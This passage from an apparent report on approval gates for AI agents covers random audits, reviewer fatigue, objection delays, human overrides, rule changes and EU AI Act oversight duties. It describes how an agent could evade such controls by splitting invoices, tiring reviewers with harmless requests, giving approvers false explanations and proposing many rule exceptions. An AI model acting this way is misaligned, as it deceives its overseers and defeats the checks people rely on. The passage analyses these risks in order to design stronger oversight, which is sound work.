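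Random checks make steering less reliable. If the gate sends a random 5% of clear approvals to a person, the chance that at least one of four split invoices gets checked is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Over 20 purchases split this way, it is about 98%. But each $500 invoice looks normal on its own, so the check helps only if the person also looks at the supplier's other recent invoices.

The number of escalated requests matters as well as their content. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer checking 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be difficult. In one version, the reviewer was fully reliable for the first 25 requests, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. Escalating 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. Escalating everything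 did worse because Turan assumed that reviewers tire, and no human took part, so companies can't use these figures to decide how much to escalate. The model also implies that an agent can wear a reviewer down with harmless requests. Escalating fewer routine actions delayed this in the simulation but did not prevent it.

Turan also had a language model label the risk of the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, and found only moderate agreement among them. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. A company has to settle such disagreements when it writes the rule, and its choice determines which actions its approvers will see.

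Researchers have tested the automated parts of escalation much more than the human part. *Parallax* (2026) describes a gate that checks actions with fixed rules, then with two kinds of AI model, and finally with a person. Of 280 simulated attacks, one reached the last stage. In a separate test of 12 unclear cases, four reached it, and software supplied the person's answers. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that checks whether an agent could undo an action. One version refuses and another prompts the user, but published comparisons exist only for the first. With one small model, that version raised the agent's average score from 0.35 to 0.46 on airline tasks and lowered it from 0.21 to 0.11 on retail tasks.

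Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar combination already in use at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. Engineers there forbid the most dangerous commands with fixed rules and leave most others to the classifier. One of them personally reviews any work that affects other teams. This is a customer story published by Anthropic, which sells the product, and it gives no error rates.

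### Approval unless someone objects

With a delay, the rule's approval takes effect unless a person objects in time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes this for medium-risk actions but does not test it. The user sees a notice, for example that the agent has drafted an email, and has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel the action.

A veto stops a bad request only if someone sees the notice in time and judges the request correctly. If people look at 30% of the notices in time and recognise 60% of the bad requests they look at, the veto stops 18% of the bad requests that pass the rule. Thirty seconds is very little time for someone who is in a meeting or whose agent sends a notice every minute.

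Under this design, an action goes ahead after a delay unless someone objects, whereas AWS's guidance is to block it when nobody answers. The agent therefore doesn't have to persuade anyone, so a delay suits actions that are usually harmless and that somebody has a strong reason to watch. The DAO's waiting period worked because thousands of people knew about the theft and wanted their money back. An ordinary company's payments are rarely watched that closely, and the delay also holds up all the legitimate payments.

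### Letting a person override the rule

Letting a person override the gate is the simplest remedy for wrongful refusals. It would have allowed the urgent $520 repair that the payment gate blocked. But it also makes persuasion possible again, because an agent whose request fails the rule can explain to that person why its case is an exception, and the explanation may be false.

Human overrides have had more real-world testing than the other designs, because every soft block lets a person override it. The results are mixed. The Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click, while some of the Philadelphia doctors who insisted on a dangerous drug combination were right to do so. Nobody was trying to persuade the trader or the doctors, so these cases are better evidence about haste and legitimate exceptions than about manipulation.

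A company can keep some of the benefit of a fixed rule by giving the override to someone who doesn't deal with the agent and who sees the request and the company's own records, but not the agent's explanation. For the $520 repair, this reviewer could check the maintenance ticket or phone the building manager. But if the deciding facts aren't in any record, the reviewer will have to rely on somebody's account of them.

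An override should also apply only to the request it was granted for. If a person approves one late invoice, the gate should still refuse the next one, because otherwise the approval would have changed the rule.

### Persuading the person who writes the rule

Every rule needs repairs, and someone has to decide on them. A requester who can't persuade the gate can try to persuade this person instead. The requester may have a good argument, because gates do wrongly refuse some requests, which makes an exception look reasonable.

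Each success with a rule's author can gain an agent more than a success with an approver, because one exception can cover many requests. Suppose an agent plans 50 bad requests. If it deceives an approver 20% of the time, about 10 get through. If it instead proposes an exception that covers all 50, and the rule's author accepts such a proposal 5% of the time, 2.5 get through on average. But if it can make ten different proposals, and the author's decisions are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the average rises to about 20.

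Someone writing a rule has some advantages over an approver, because there is usually no deadline, colleagues can read the proposed wording, and the company can test it. People lose these advantages when they change rules in the middle of their work. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off its permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These users were probably tired of prompts rather than persuaded by an argument, but clicking "don't ask again" still turns one approval into a standing rule. AWS advises limiting each such permission to a specific command or resource, making it easy to revoke, and either excluding high-risk actions or requiring people to confirm them again at intervals.

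The most basic safeguard is to prevent the requester from changing the rule. Hightower, who writes a newsletter on AI engineering, points out that Claude Code ignores instructions in a project's own settings file to switch on auto mode. Otherwise, when a user downloads a stranger's project, the stranger could control how strictly Claude Code checks it.

Delaying rule changes helps because a changed rule can do harm immediately. In the system that Pacella and colleagues built, a new policy applies from the next decision, which is useful if the change closes a gap but dangerous if it opens one. A company could let changes that only make the rule stricter take effect at once and delay all others by several days. It would still need a quick way to undo a stricter rule that blocked urgent requests.

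*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) shows that requiring more committee members to agree reduces bad approvals but increases wrongful refusals. If three people must all sign a rule change and each judges independently, a false argument that deceives each of them 20% of the time succeeds 0.8% of the time. But if each accepts a good repair 90% of the time, 27% of good repairs fail. That may be too many for everyday payments, but rule changes are rarer and can usually wait for a second attempt. As with signatures on payments, the benefit depends on independent judgment, so each person should examine the wording and the evidence before hearing what the others think.

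A company can also run the old and new rules on past requests and review every case where the decisions differ. This shows which good requests the new rules would start refusing and which bad ones they would start approving. The company needs a fairly large set of past requests. If a change lets through 1% of the bad requests that the old rules stopped, a test on 100 of those requests has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a test on 300 has a 95% chance. The past requests came from people and agents who were dealing with the old rules. A requester who adapts to the new rules may find a gap that no past request used, so the company should also have someone try to defeat the new rules before they take effect.

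The evidence on delays and multiple signatures comes from individual approvals, so their value for rule changes is only inferred. The case for testing rule changes is stronger, because researchers who repaired gates and then retested them found new errors.

### Legal duties of human oversight

The law sometimes limits which of these designs a company can use. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many used in recruitment, credit and border control. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

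The effect of this on an approval gate depends on whether the AI makes requests or refuses them. If the AI makes requests, the power to reverse or stop its actions lets people be stricter than the rule, which fits double approval or a rule that sets a minimum. If a high-risk AI system refuses requests, such as loan applications, the power to reverse its output is a power to override refusals, so the law requires the step that persuasion can exploit. This may well be right for loans, where the applicant is a person who could lose a lot from a wrongful refusal. Most coding and purchasing agents probably fall outside the high-risk category.

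The Act requires a form of double approval in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits. Nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Requiring separate verification matters because double-checks are not always independent in practice, and nurses' double-checks seldom are.

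These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act and explains that the technical standards and national bodies companies needed to comply were late.

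Article 14 also requires that the people in charge be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this requirement is hard to enforce and that the Act pays too little attention to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The experiments on persuasion partly support this criticism, since telling investors about a chatbot's conflict of interest did not detectably change their choices. An approver who knows about automation bias but has to review 500 requests in a morning will probably still miss most of the bad ones.
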